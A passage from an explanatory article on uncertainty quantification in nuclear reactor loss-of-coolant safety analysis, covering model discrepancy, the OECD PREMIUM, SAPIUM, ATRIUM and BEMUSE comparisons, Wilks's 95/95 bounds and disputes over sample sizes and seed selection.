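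Now suppose an analyst uses Bayesian calibration, leaves out δ, and starts from a broad prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Each test alone would determine θ with a standard deviation of 10/200, or 0.05. Four tests together reduce this to 0.05/√4, or 0.025. The posterior mean is again 1.10, but the 95% range is only 1.05 to 1.15, which excludes all four multipliers in the table.

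### Why the range shrinks when the model is wrong

Without δ, and with a prior too broad to matter, the standard deviation of θ after n tests is

σ_θ = σ_ε / (|b| · √n)

The differences between measurement and calculation do not appear in this formula. If further tests have the same average and scatter as the first four, the 95% ranges become:

| Number of tests | Bayesian calibration without δ | CIRCE |
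|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05 to 1.15 | 0.86 to 1.34 |
| 100 | 1.09 to 1.11 | 0.86 to 1.34 |
| 10,000 | 1.099 to 1.101 | 0.86 to 1.34 |

The analyst has assumed that one value of θ is right for every test and that thermocouple error explains all the remaining differences. Random thermocouple error averages out, so more data make the analyst surer of the best-fitting value. But that value can still fit individual tests badly. In test A, the calculated temperature is 34 °C too high after calibration, more than three times the standard deviation of the thermocouple error.

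Suppose the code omits a process that cools the rods by 20 °C on average in the tests but does not occur in the plant. Calibration compensates by raising the heat-transfer multiplier to 1.10. If the plant's temperature responds to the multiplier as the test temperatures did, the code will predict a plant temperature 20 °C too low, while the range from 100 tests allows for an error of only about 2 °C.

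Including δ prevents this false precision. If all the tests share an unknown discrepancy with a standard deviation of σ_δ, then

σ_θ = √(σ_δ² + σ_ε²/n) / |b|

With σ_δ at 24 °C, the standard deviation of θ stays at about 0.12 however many tests the analyst adds, because the tests cannot determine a discrepancy they all share. A multiplier of 1.10 with no discrepancy fits the average just as well as a multiplier of 1.00 with a discrepancy of −20 °C, so the analyst has to rely on prior assumptions to distinguish them. Wu and colleagues describe one approach, which is to divide the tests into one group for estimating θ and another for learning δ.

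CIRCE can also miss an error shared by every test. It detects errors that vary between tests because they add to the scatter, but a shared error only moves the mean. The best protection is to check the ranges against data from a different facility.

### PREMIUM: setting ranges on one facility and predicting another

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency organised such a trial, PREMIUM, between 2012 and 2015. It followed BEMUSE, an earlier comparison of complete uncertainty analyses, and concentrated on the input ranges. Sixteen organisations from eleven countries took part, including regulators, research institutes and universities. They used several system codes and could choose their own method, of which CIRCE was the most popular.

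The participants set their ranges from six reflood tests at FEBA, a German facility with 25 full-length, electrically heated rods. The tests combined two inlet speeds with three pressures. Each participant identified the parameters that most affected the results, usually heat transfer and friction between steam and water, and inferred ranges for them. They first applied those ranges to the same six tests, a step called confirmation. For validation, they then predicted the results of six tests at PERICLES in France without seeing the measurements.

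PERICLES was a harder case because it had 357 rods in three assemblies side by side. In most of the tests the middle assembly was hotter than its neighbours, so steam and water could move sideways in ways that FEBA could not reproduce.

Under the specified procedure, each participant was to run the code 200 times, sort the results from lowest to highest, and take the 5th and 195th as the limits of a band. Such a band should contain about 94.5% of outcomes. The French institute IRSN counted how many measurements the bands actually contained:

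| | FEBA | PERICLES |
|---|---|---|
| Cladding temperatures | 88% | 60% |
| Quench times | 77% | 70% |
| All measurements | 83% | 65% |

About one measurement in six fell outside the bands at the facility that had supplied the data, and about one in three did at the new facility. The share of participants whose bands contained the measured PERICLES value ranged from 37% to 87%, depending on the measurement.

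Some of the misses had causes other than bad ranges. The specification gave a slightly wrong starting temperature for the PERICLES rods, and participants complained that it described the housing and its heat losses poorly. The bands also covered the code's output but did not necessarily allow for measurement error. These problems probably do not explain the whole shortfall, because coverage was already too low at FEBA.

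Six of the sixteen PERICLES contributions enclosed the data satisfactorily, and all six had wide or very wide bands. One came from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, which relied largely on expert judgement. CIRCE users generally had narrower bands, which missed the data more often. Enclosing the data is not enough to show that a method is good, because any band will do so if it is wide enough. IRSN scored participants separately on how informative their bands were and how well they agreed with the data, and those who did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

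The choice of method affected the results more than the choice of code did. CEA and the Belgian organisation Bel V both used CIRCE with the same version of CATHARE, but CEA's PERICLES bands were of medium width and Bel V's were narrow. IRSN used a different method with the same version of CATHARE, and its bands were very wide.

Participants also chose which measurements to fit. Two Korean organisations, KAERI and KINS, used only cladding temperatures from FEBA and left out the quench times. Their bands then did not contain those times.

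Some participants also recalibrated the code, moving its nominal result to fit FEBA better. A few obtained parameter ranges that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency called physically unrealistic because they were smaller than the accuracy the experiments could attain. Where participants compared results with and without recalibration, the PERICLES predictions were better without it, probably because recalibration had fitted the code to some of FEBA's peculiarities as if they were general properties of the physics.

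The report also warns against transferring a range from one analysis to another. The range for a parameter depends on which other parameters the analyst estimated alongside it. If an analyst leaves out friction between steam and water, for instance, the heat-transfer range has to cover errors that come from friction. Another analyst who uses that range and adds one for friction may count the same error twice.

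### The SAPIUM guidance

Participants in PREMIUM had made many of these choices by habit because no common guidance existed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *SAPIUM*, published in 2023 after a project that ran from 2017 to 2019, sets out a procedure. It does not prescribe one statistical method. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency divides the work into five elements:

1. **Specify the problem.** State what the ranges are for, choose the outputs to compare, and rank the important phenomena.
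2. **Assess the experiments.** Describe the available tests and their measurement errors, judge whether they suit the accident, and decide which to use for setting the ranges and which to keep for validation.
3. **Assess the simulation model.** Choose the code, build the model of each test, and confirm by sensitivity analysis which inputs matter.
4. **Quantify the inputs.** Infer the ranges, combine them if there are several estimates, and confirm them on the tests that supplied the data.
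5. **Validate the ranges.** Apply them to the tests kept aside, and go back to an earlier element if the agreement is poor.

Much of this resembles CSAU. The main addition is that the ranges need to be validated separately from the code, because a code can have a small average error and still have ranges that are too narrow.

### What ATRIUM found

SAPIUM contained no full application, so the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency launched another project, ATRIUM, to try it out. Ghione and colleagues reported on ATRIUM's first two exercises in November 2025, when 21 institutions were taking part. The exercise on critical flow had 16 contributions, and the one on heat transfer after the critical heat flux had 10.

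The result they describe as most important is that only hierarchical methods passed the confirmation test, which required the calculated bands to contain at least 95% of the measurements used to set the ranges. A hierarchical method, such as CIRCE, lets the parameter vary from test to test and estimates its spread. The methods that failed assumed one fixed value for all tests. The invented example above behaves the same way, so the result is plausible. It still needs some caution, because CEA developed CIRCE and the team was still writing the article that would explain the finding.

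CEA's critical-flow analysis shows how wide realistic ranges can be. The multiplier on flashing had a median of 1.41 and a 95% range of 0.53 to 3.72, while the one on wall friction ran from 0.50 to 1.93. The resulting uncertainty bands missed only 3 of the 275 measurements used to set the ranges, and none of those kept for validation.

However, CEA had first removed all tests with nozzles shorter than three times their diameter. Flow through such nozzles depends strongly on details of their shape and is difficult to model with CATHARE. Most other participants also discarded short nozzles, often because their codes calculated the flow badly. Discarding them is defensible if the plant's break resembles a longer pipe. Otherwise, it removes the largest errors from the data and makes the ranges too narrow for that plant.

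Participants in the heat-transfer exercise disagreed about which experiments were relevant. Four institutions ranked the tests from a facility called THTF as the least representative of the accident, and three ranked them as the most representative. The participants also used different codes and modelling strategies, and their results differed. They agreed that the guidance reduces the role of expert judgement and makes experts justify their choices, but does not replace the experts.

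The third exercise used data from the Large Scale Test Facility, an integral facility in Japan. Participants discussed the results at the project's last meeting in November 2025, when the final report was still in preparation, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ATRIUM Project spotlights best practices in nuclear thermal-hydraulics uncertainty quantification*. A month later, GRS (2025) described its continuing work on inverse methods for its code ATHLET. It had examined reflood tests from FEBA, PERICLES and FLECHT, and said it still needed a larger experimental database, among other improvements.

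## From many code runs to a 95/95 bound

Once every uncertain input has a range and a distribution, the analyst has to calculate the resulting uncertainty in the peak cladding temperature. Sampling the inputs at random until the distribution of results is clear would take thousands of runs, and a system code is usually too slow for that. The CSAU demonstration therefore replaced the code with a fast approximation. Most later methods run the code itself, often only 59 or 124 times, and use a statistical result from 1941 to obtain a bound from those runs.

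### The response surface in the CSAU demonstration

Boyack and colleagues fitted a response surface, a simple formula that approximates the code's output from its inputs. For the blowdown peak they varied seven inputs: the power of the hottest fuel relative to the average, the conductance of the gap between pellet and cladding, the fuel's conductivity, the heat transfer from fuel to coolant, the break's discharge coefficient, the pumps' behaviour, and the temperature below which liquid can wet the cladding again. They gave each input a uniform distribution, in which all values in the range are equally likely, because the published data did not support any particular shape and a uniform distribution assumes the least prior knowledge.

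They built the surfaces from 184 peak temperatures calculated with TRAC. For 22 of these they had changed one input, for 98 two inputs, for 57 three and for 7 four. The combined changes show how inputs interact, which single changes cannot do. They then drew 50,000 random sets of inputs, evaluated the formula for each set, and read off the mean and the 95th percentile. Finally they added the biases for effects that the surfaces did not include. The results, converted to degrees Celsius, were as follows (some sums differ by a degree because of rounding):

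| | Blowdown peak | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 628 | 526 | 403 |
| 95th percentile | 786 | 759 | 724 |
| Sum of biases | +61 | +47 | +131 |
| Mean with biases | 689 | 572 | 534 |
| 95th percentile with biases | 847 | 806 | 856 |

The final figure was 856 °C, about 350 degrees below the limit. Applying the biases moved the highest 95th percentile from the blowdown peak to the second reflood peak. Uncertainty grew as the accident went on. The 95th percentile was 158 degrees above the mean for the blowdown peak and 321 degrees above it for the second reflood peak.

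Four of the five biases accounted for dissolved nitrogen and the three scale-related faults in TRAC. The fifth accounted for conditions in the hottest channel of the core, which TRAC could have modelled but the team left out to save money. This fifth bias raised the blowdown peak by 35 degrees and the first reflood peak by 14, and lowered the second reflood peak by 8. The two largest biases on the second reflood peak, for the heat-transfer formula and steam binding, totalled 148 degrees. A better code could have removed both without any change to the plant.

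The demonstration gave a 95th percentile but no confidence level. With 50,000 samples, the random sampling error is negligible, but taking more samples does not reduce the error in the formula itself.

### Why analysts moved to direct sampling

A typical response surface is a quadratic formula:

T ≈ b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here the x's are the inputs, the b's are coefficients the analyst fits to the code's results, and the last sum runs over all pairs of inputs. With n inputs, the formula has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, and the analyst needs at least as many calculated temperatures as coefficients. Seven inputs give 36 coefficients, 14 give 120, and 100 give 5,151.

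French (2010), in *Response Surface Modeling of a Large Break Loss of Coolant Accident*, fitted such a formula with 14 inputs to 150 runs of the RELAP code and tested it on 24 more. Its predicted temperatures were off by up to about 83 °C for the runs used in fitting and up to about 125 °C for the new ones. The formula gave a 95th percentile of 994 °C. French suggested adding the 125 °C error to this as a bias, which gives 1,119 °C and uses more than half of the margin to the limit. A better choice of inputs and more runs would probably improve the fit but would also require more work.

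GRS instead applied a formula by the American statistician Samuel Wilks directly to the results of the original code. According to Mendizábal Sanz's *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (2024), most licensing methods now do the same, and Westinghouse replaced a response-surface method with one based on Wilks's formula.

Response surfaces still have one advantage over Wilks's method, which gives little more than a bound, because they show how much each input matters. In French's model, break size had by far the largest effect, and the power of the hottest fuel was also among the most important inputs. French notes that regulators often ask for the inputs of the hottest run, but that no conclusion should be drawn from this one run because all its inputs varied at random together.

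### Wilks's formula

Walter Shewhart, a founder of factory quality control, wanted to use a sample to calculate limits that would contain, with a stated confidence, a stated share of all items produced. Wilks took up this problem and showed in 1941 that the sorted values of the sample can serve as the limits, whatever the distribution.

The simplest case takes only a few lines to derive. Let Q be the true 95th percentile of the peak temperature, which nobody knows. One random run has a 95% chance of giving a result at or below Q. If the N runs are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 0.95^N. Only in that case does the highest result fail to exceed Q. The highest of N results is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with confidence

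β = 1 − 0.95^N

For 58 runs this is 94.9%, and for 59 it is 95.15%, so 59 is the smallest number that gives a 95/95 bound.

The number of runs required does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs. Each run draws a new value for every input at once, and the derivation uses only the resulting temperature and its chance of lying below Q. An analysis with 100 uncertain inputs therefore needs 59 runs, the same as one with seven. Extra inputs still add work, because each needs a defensible distribution.

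The derivation requires each run to be an independent random draw. Some sampling schemes, such as Latin hypercube sampling, spread the values of each input evenly over its range. This suits fitting a response surface, but the runs are no longer independent, so the formula does not strictly apply.

French checked the formula by treating the response surface as the true plant and repeating the 59-run analysis 1,000 times. The highest temperature from each set of 59 runs fell below the true 95th percentile in 37 of the repetitions, compared with the 48 expected. The largest shortfall was 48 °C.

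The second "95" in 95/95, the confidence level, substantially increases the number of runs needed. The chance that the next outcome lies below the highest of N results is N/(N + 1), so an analyst who wanted only a 95% chance of this would need 19 runs. According to Mendizábal Sanz, regulators began to ask for an explicit confidence level only after Wilks's method had become popular.

### What extra runs buy

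The analyst can also use the second- or third-highest result as the bound, provided there are more runs. If the k-th highest result serves as the bound, the confidence is

β = 1 − Σ C(N, j) · 0.05^j · 0.95^(N−j), with j from 0 to k − 1

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. The sum is the chance that fewer than k of the runs exceed the true 95th percentile. For 95% confidence, the second-highest result requires 93 runs, the third-highest 124 and the fourth-highest 153.

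Suppose that an analyst makes 124 runs, and that these are the highest temperatures after 59, 93 and 124 of them (all invented):

| Runs | Three highest results | Result used as the bound | Margin to 1,204 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,012, 961 and 948 °C | Highest, 1,012 °C | 192 °C |
| 93 | 1,012, 983 and 961 °C | Second-highest, 983 °C | 221 °C |
| 124 | 1,012, 983 and 979 °C | Third-highest, 979 °C | 225 °C |

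All three are valid 95/95 bounds if the analyst chose the number of runs beforehand. The larger samples usually give a lower bound because they estimate the 95th percentile more precisely. On average, the highest of 59 results covers 98.3% of outcomes, the second-highest of 93 covers 97.9%, and the third-highest of 124 covers 97.6%. With larger samples, the bound also varies less from one set of runs to another. In French's simulations, the worst bound from the highest of 124 results was only 14 °C too low.

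If the output follows a known distribution, such as the normal, an analyst can usually obtain a lower 95/95 bound from the same runs. Mendizábal Sanz would require strong evidence that the distribution fits. Analysts using the usual statistical tests assume that it fits until the data show otherwise, whereas a cautious regulator should assume that it does not.

### The dispute over several criteria

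Each run also gives values for oxidation and hydrogen, which have their own numerical limits. Specialists have disagreed about whether 59 runs are still enough for all three criteria.

Guba, Makai and Pál argued for a joint bound on a code's outputs. If each of three outputs has a 5% chance of exceeding its own bound, the chance that at least one does so can be anything from 5% to 15%, depending on how the outputs are related. In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (2002), Pál and Makai warned that testing related outputs separately could lead to false decisions about safety. Their *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005) contains an example with 100 simulated runs and two weakly correlated outputs. Each output stayed within its range in 98 runs, but both did in only 96. At 95% confidence, each output alone had at least a 93.8% chance of being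 acceptable, while the two together had at least a 91.1% chance.

The joint bound follows from an extension of Wilks's method that Abraham Wald published in 1943. The analyst uses the highest temperature from all the runs as the first bound and sets that run aside. The highest oxidation among the remaining runs is the second bound, and the analyst sets that run aside too. The highest hydrogen production among the rest is the third bound. Three runs lie on the edge of the region below the bounds, so the confidence is the same as for the third-highest value of a single output, which requires 124 runs. Using the overall maximum of each output instead can only enlarge the region, so the guarantee still holds.

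In a 2004 paper, Graham Wallis and William Nutt argued that fewer runs can be enough. They read the regulation as a set of separate demands, each of which applies to 95% of the distribution of one output. The analyst then needs confidence that the highest temperature from the runs exceeds the 95th percentile for temperature, that the highest oxidation exceeds the 95th percentile for oxidation, and so on. The confidence that all of these hold depends on how the outputs are correlated. If the three outputs always rise and fall together, 59 runs give 95.15% confidence. If they are independent, 59 runs give 0.9515³, or 86%, and the analyst needs 80 runs. Eighty runs are enough for any correlation, because the three chances of failure then add up to less than 5%.

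A second argument for 59 runs starts from the limits instead of the calculated bounds, and counts a run as a success if it meets all three limits. If all 59 runs succeed, the same calculation as for a single output gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes meet all three limits together. This is a special case of the sign test, a method based on counting successes. Pál and Makai themselves recommend the sign test for several outputs. They still accuse Wallis of misinterpreting the statistics, but don't explain how.

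Much of the disagreement disappears once each number of runs is matched to the claim it supports:

| Claim to be made with 95% confidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of outcomes meet all three limits | 59, if every run meets all three |
| The highest value of each output covers 95% of that output's own distribution | 59 to 80, depending on correlation |
| At least 95% of outcomes lie below all three calculated bounds at once | 124 |
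| At least 95% of outcomes meet all three limits, shown by testing each criterion separately | 244 for each criterion |

The last figure comes from Mendizábal Sanz. This option needs the most code runs because each criterion has to hold for 98.33% of outcomes with 98.33% confidence to keep the total chance of failure at 5%.

Mendizábal Sanz writes that the 1988 rule leaves open whether its "high level of probability" applies to each criterion or to all of them together, and considers the joint reading safer. 59 successful runs are enough to show that the criteria are met, even under the joint reading. An operator who also wants to claim a certain margin on all three outputs, for instance to justify higher power, must rely on the calculated bounds, which requires 124 runs. According to French, AREVA's method used 59 runs and Westinghouse's used 124.

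In a real accident, the correlation between cladding temperature and oxidation probably favours Wallis and Nutt. Hotter cladding oxidises faster, so the run with the highest temperature will often have some of the highest oxidation. But an analyst who wants credit for this has to estimate the correlation, whereas Wald's bound holds whatever the correlation is.

### Choosing among samples

The computer generates each random sample from a starting number called a seed, which determines the inputs. Changing the seed therefore changes the maximum. In French's simulations, the highest of 59 temperatures varied from one set of runs to the next with a standard deviation of about 50 °C.

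This makes it tempting to try several seeds. Suppose that an analyst carries out the 59-run analysis three times and reports only the lowest of the three maxima. That figure is a valid bound only if all three maxima exceed the true 95th percentile, so the confidence is

(1 − 0.95⁵⁹)³ = 0.9515³ ≈ 86%

With ten seeds, the confidence drops to 61%. Nothing in the submitted calculation would look wrong, since each set of 59 runs is valid on its own. If the analyst reports all 177 runs from three seeds as one planned sample, the fourth-highest result is a valid 95/95 bound.

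Deciding when to stop after seeing the results has a similar effect. Suppose one of 59 runs exceeds the limit, and the analyst then makes 34 more and applies the rule for the second-highest of 93. This gives the analyst two chances to pass. If exactly 5% of outcomes exceed the limit, the chance of passing is 4.8% at the first attempt plus 2.6% at the second, so the confidence is about 92.5%.

The remedy is to fix and record, before the first run, the seed, the number of runs and the rank of the result to be used. A reviewer can then regenerate the inputs and check that the analyst used them. The analyst could still have secretly tried other seeds before recording one, unless the regulator or another outside party chose the seed. Keeping the same seed also helps if the analyst later corrects an error in the code, because the change in the result then comes from the correction and not from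 a new draw.

Pál and Makai saw a deeper fault in the variation between samples. They drew 58 values from a distribution whose 95th percentile was 27.7 and obtained a maximum of 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples of the same size, and 224 of the new maxima were higher than 45. They concluded that a larger safety margin is needed. However, the method performed as intended in their test, since 949 of the 1,000 maxima exceeded the true 95th percentile, almost exactly the predicted share. It does not guarantee that a second sample will have a lower maximum than the first, and two independent samples of the same size are equally likely to have the higher one. The example does show that a bound from a small sample can vary widely when the distribution has a long upper tail, as the maxima ranged from 22.6 to 132.

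### Runs that fail

System codes sometimes stop before the simulated accident is over, for example because the numerical solution breaks down. If an analyst replaces these runs with new ones, the bound covers 95% of only those outcomes for which the code finishes, and the missing outcomes may well be the most extreme. If the code fails for 5% of the input sets and these are the hottest cases, the bound covers only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of all outcomes.

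Ideally the analyst finds out why the run failed and repeats it with the same inputs, for instance with a smaller time step. If that does not work, the safe course is to count the failed run as hotter than all the others. If one of 93 planned runs fails, the second-highest result is then the highest of the 92 completed runs, and the bound keeps its 95% confidence. This method allows for two failures in a plan of 124 runs, but none in a plan of 59.

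### Wrong input distributions

Wilks's formula works for any output distribution, but it relies on the assumed input distributions being correct. If the assumed inputs give the peak temperature a normal distribution with a mean of 800 °C and a standard deviation of 60 °C, its 95th percentile is 899 °C. If the correct inputs would give the same mean but a standard deviation of 90 °C, the true 95th percentile is 948 °C, and only about 86% of outcomes fall below 899 °C. More runs do not correct this error. The maximum of 59 runs will often be well above 899 °C, which gives some accidental protection, but a very large sample would give a precise estimate of 899 °C, which is too low.

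A distribution can also be wrong in the cautious direction. French notes that the industry used a flat distribution for break size, although experts consulted by the NRC judged that larger pipe breaks are rarer, with a probability roughly proportional to the diameter to the power of −1.5. Because break size strongly affects the temperature, adopting the experts' distribution would substantially lower the calculated 95th percentile without any change to the physics of the accident.

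An analyst can look for the worst result over a set of possible input distributions instead of defending one distribution for each input. Stenger, Gamboa and colleagues (2019) did this for an intermediate-size break in a simplified reactor model in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification of a Risk Measurement from a Thermal-Hydraulic Code*. They ran CATHARE 1,000 times with 27 uncertain inputs, used a statistical test to identify nine that clearly influenced the peak temperature, and fitted a fast approximation to the code as a function of those nine. They then allowed each input to have any distribution with a given range, mean and variance, and searched for the combination that gave the highest 95th percentile of the peak temperature.

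That set contains infinitely many distributions, but a theorem shows that if only the range, mean and variance of an input are fixed, the worst case occurs when that input takes at most three values. The search therefore only has to find those values and their probabilities. This still takes a lot of computing, because nine inputs with three values each give 19,683 combinations for every candidate. The calculation for a single temperature threshold took about a day.

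With the distributions originally assumed, the 95th percentile was between 736 and 747 °C, depending on how the team estimated it. The worst case was 788 °C. An error in the shape of the distributions could therefore raise the result by about 40 to 50 degrees in this example. That would matter much more to a plant close to the limit than to one with a margin of several hundred degrees.

The method brings a conservative calculation back into BEPU, but applies it to the distributions of the inputs instead of their values. As with other bounding methods, the worst case is physically implausible, because real heat-transfer coefficients do not jump between three values. How pessimistic the bound is depends on which properties of the distributions the analyst fixes. In a simpler test on river flooding, fixing only the mean of each input gave a much higher bound, while fixing three properties brought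 it close to the original result. Stenger and colleagues recommend using the method with fewer than ten inputs, so analysts first have to discard the rest and rely on an approximation to the code. This brings back the main weakness of response surfaces. The search also assumes that the stated ranges are right and that the inputs are independent.

### What 95/95 says about the plant

Suppose an analyst follows the method correctly and reports a 95/95 bound of 1,012 °C. This means that, if the inputs follow the stated distributions and the procedure is repeated many times with new random samples, at least 95% of the repetitions would give a value that at least 95% of the code's results do not exceed.

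The 95% confidence applies to the procedure. The figure of 1,012 °C either covers 95% of the results or does not, and the formula does not give the probability that it does. A Bayesian analysis can give that probability, but it requires a prior belief about how often the limit is exceeded. Mendizábal Sanz shows that the answer agrees with Wilks's formula if the analyst starts as though one earlier trial had exceeded the limit, an assumption that some authors call the Wallis prior. If the analyst instead starts by treating every probability of exceeding the limit as equally likely, 58 successful runs are enough.

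The other 95% reflects uncertainty both in inputs that vary from one accident to the next, such as the reactor's power at the moment of the break, and in fixed facts that nobody knows exactly. It therefore does not mean that 19 out of 20 such accidents would stay below the bound. If the heat-transfer formula in the code is 10% too optimistic, it is too optimistic in every accident, and the plant might stay below the bound every time or exceed it every time. The figure also does not include the very small chance that a large break happens at all.

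The bound places no limit on the hottest 5% of results. Two plants can have the same 95/95 bound even if the worst cases of one are just above it and those of the other are far above the temperature at which the cladding fails. An analyst worried about the worst cases can choose a higher percentile, but the number of runs needed rises quickly. Covering 99% of outcomes with 95% confidence takes 299 runs.

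Finally, the runs sample the code's results, and the plant may behave differently. The bound leaves out the model discrepancy δ unless the analyst has included it in the input ranges or added it as a bias. Increasing the number of runs from 59 to 59,000 would not correct this omission.

The same holds for any quantity in the code that the analyst keeps fixed. Pál and Makai call such quantities latent data and say that whether to vary or fix them is a matter of engineering judgement. That judgement can be wrong. When Guba and Trosztel used the code ATHLET to simulate an experiment on a small test facility, parameters that had seemed unimportant, such as the roughness of the pipe walls and the number of bubbles per unit of volume, considerably affected the water levels.

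## What blind comparisons between teams have shown

A 95/95 bound depends on one team's code, cells and input ranges. When several teams analyse the same accident, the differences between their results show how much those choices matter. If the accident was an experiment, the measurements also show whose bounds were right. In a blind comparison, the strictest kind, the teams submit their predictions before they see the measurements. Teams in PREMIUM did this for the PERICLES tests, and about a third of the measurements fell outside the predicted bands.

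Glaeser names two main international comparisons of complete uncertainty analyses, the Uncertainty Methods Study and BEMUSE (Best Estimate Methods – Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation). Most teams in both sampled their inputs, but one used a different approach.

### Extrapolating past errors instead of sampling inputs

The University of Pisa derives uncertainty from the errors the code made in earlier calculations. Its Uncertainty Method based on Accuracy Extrapolation (UMAE) dates from the 1990s. Petruzzi, Fiori and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Qualified Database for Uncertainty Evaluation*, describe how it works:

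1. The analyst calculates integral tests of the same kind of accident in facilities of different sizes, dividing each facility into cells by the same rules.
2. A procedure based on Fourier transforms reduces the mismatch between the calculated and measured curves to a single number. The analyst accepts only calculations that meet set criteria.
3. The analyst checks that the important phenomena, and the code's ability to predict them, do not change as the facilities get larger.
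4. The analyst builds the plant model by the same rules and checks that the calculated accident resembles the tests.
5. The errors from the tests become the uncertainty band around the plant calculation.

In 2000 the Pisa group extended this into CIAU (Code with the capability of Internal Assessment of Uncertainty), which stores the errors in tables for reuse. CIAU treats errors in a quantity and errors in timing separately and then combines them, so its uncertainty bands are very wide wherever a curve is steep. For example, if the cladding is heating at 50 °C per second, a two-second timing error changes the temperature at a given moment by 100 °C.

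With the method of Petruzzi and colleagues, the analyst does not have to choose uncertain inputs or defend a range for each one. They also point out that every run in a sampling analysis uses the same code and cells, so if these are wrong, all the runs are wrong. But their method needs relevant experiments, and they concede that its way of combining errors from different sources has no basis in fundamental principles. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011) adds that the method does not account for errors that cancel. The NRC objected to Siemens's similar method for the same reason. The third step is also a strong assumption, because TRAC's error in downcomer bypass changed sign between small models and a full-size vessel.

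*An Integrated Approach for Characterization of Uncertainty* (Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh, 2013) combines the two approaches. Its method first samples the inputs and the alternative models inside the code, then uses integral tests to correct the resulting distribution. The correction is meant to cover part of what sampling leaves out, including the user's choices.

### The Uncertainty Methods Study

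The Uncertainty Methods Study began in 1996 and compared five methods on one small-break test at Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, which has 1/48 of a plant's volume. The break was 5% of the cold leg's area, and the high-pressure emergency pumps did not work. Three teams sampled their inputs statistically. Britain's AEA Technology also set input ranges, but its analysts chose the combinations of values without using statistics. The University of Pisa used the Uncertainty Methodology based on Accuracy Extrapolation (UMAE).

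According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the teams made about 340 runs and obtained ranges that enclosed the measurements. The ranges were similar for pressure and for the amount of water in the circuit, but differed significantly for the peak cladding temperature of the hottest rod. Pisa's results depended on which code it used, possibly because it had used ten experiments for RELAP and only five for CATHARE. The agency's summary does not describe the study as blind, and one of the study's stated aims was to compare the ranges with the measurements, so the fact that the ranges enclosed the measurements is weaker evidence than a successful blind prediction would be.

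### BEMUSE on the LOFT test

BEMUSE started in 2004 with test L2-5 at LOFT, the large-break test in which the experimenters disconnected the pumps from their flywheels. An International Standard Problem had used this test more than 20 years earlier, so the teams knew the measurements. The organisers at Pisa gave them all the same set of data.

Each team first made a best-estimate calculation, without estimating its uncertainty. Teams from eleven countries submitted fourteen calculations, using seven codes. They divided their models of LOFT into between 82 and 673 cells. The calculated peak cladding temperatures ranged from 92 degrees below the measured value to 188 degrees above it. All fourteen calculations met the organisers' criterion for average accuracy, even though their peak temperatures differed by up to 280 degrees. The spread was still smaller than in the earlier exercise.

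Eleven teams then did uncertainty analyses, but one sent its results too late for the comparison. The other ten used five codes between them, and some had revised their best estimates by then. Nine sampled their inputs and used Wilks's formula, and the tenth, Pisa, used CIAU. The uncertainty bands ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| | First temperature peak | Second temperature peak |
|---|---|---|
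| Largest difference between best estimates | 151 °C | 213 °C |
| Width of the bands | 138 to 471 °C | 127 to 599 °C |
| Largest difference between upper bounds | 158 °C | 208 °C |
| Bands that contained the measurement | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The Technical University of Catalonia (UPC) missed the first peak by setting its lower bound too high, an error that would be harmless in licensing. For the second peak, the upper bound from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute was below the measured temperature, which is the error that a 95/95 bound is supposed to make unlikely.

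Nine of the ten teams' bands contained the measured value. This matches the 90% of outcomes that such bands should contain, but it is weak evidence that they are reliable. All ten teams were predicting the same measurement, so their results were not independent tests, and wide bands made success easier. Timing was harder to predict. Four of the ten upper bounds for the start of accumulator injection were earlier than the measured time, and a fifth was equal to it.

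After the first round, CEA found and corrected a mistake in its model of the pipe from the accumulators. IRSN, which used the same code, tried to work as if blind and left its own calculation unchanged. The two results had been very close before CEA's correction, which suggests that both contained the same mistake.

### BEMUSE on the Zion plant

The teams then applied their methods to Zion, a four-loop Westinghouse plant in Illinois with a thermal power of 3,250 megawatts. They simulated a double-ended break of a cold leg, with no high-pressure injection. No such accident has happened at Zion, so the teams could compare their results with each other but not with measurements.

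*Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant* (Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues, 2011) describes how the organisers tried to give every team the same starting point. No further details were available from the plant, which had closed in 1998, so the organisers specified the reactor building pressure and pump speeds as functions of time. They also distributed ready-made input files for two codes and recommended ranges for 20 inputs, such as initial power, fuel conductivity and accumulator pressure.

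Thirteen best estimates of the highest cladding temperature ranged from 886 to 1,053 °C. Fourteen groups from ten countries then calculated uncertainty bands with six codes. All their upper bounds for this temperature were below the limit of 1,204 °C, though two were within 30 degrees of it. A regulator would have reached the same verdict from any of these analyses, but with very different margins.

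If every band contained the true value, all the bands would overlap. For the highest temperature during the accident, the fourteen bands overlapped by only about 15 degrees. For either the first or the second peak, they had no value in common. Some misses are expected, because even a correct band of this kind misses about one time in ten. Leaving out two groups gives an overlap of about 20 degrees for the first peak, and leaving out one group makes the remaining bands overlap for the second. Two of the three excluded groups, Japan's JNES and Russia's Gidropress, had varied only inputs from the recommended list and treated the code's physical models as exact.

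Baccou, Chojnacki and Destercke (2013), in *Information Synthesis in Uncertainty Studies*, asked whether the teams that did best on LOFT also agreed with one another on Zion. They scored each team's LOFT bands for precision and for how well they matched the measurements. UPC and the Paul Scherrer Institute had the most precise bands, but these matched the measurements worst, probably because the two teams underestimated the uncertainty of their inputs. The four highest-scoring teams agreed with one another better on Zion's temperatures than the whole group did, but usually less well than they had on LOFT.

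That result needs caution because the scores rest on four measured values from one experiment. Some teams also ranked very differently under the two scoring systems; a Czech team using ATHLET came eighth in one and second in the other. The three scorers worked at IRSN, which itself came second in one system and first in the other.

### Why the teams disagreed

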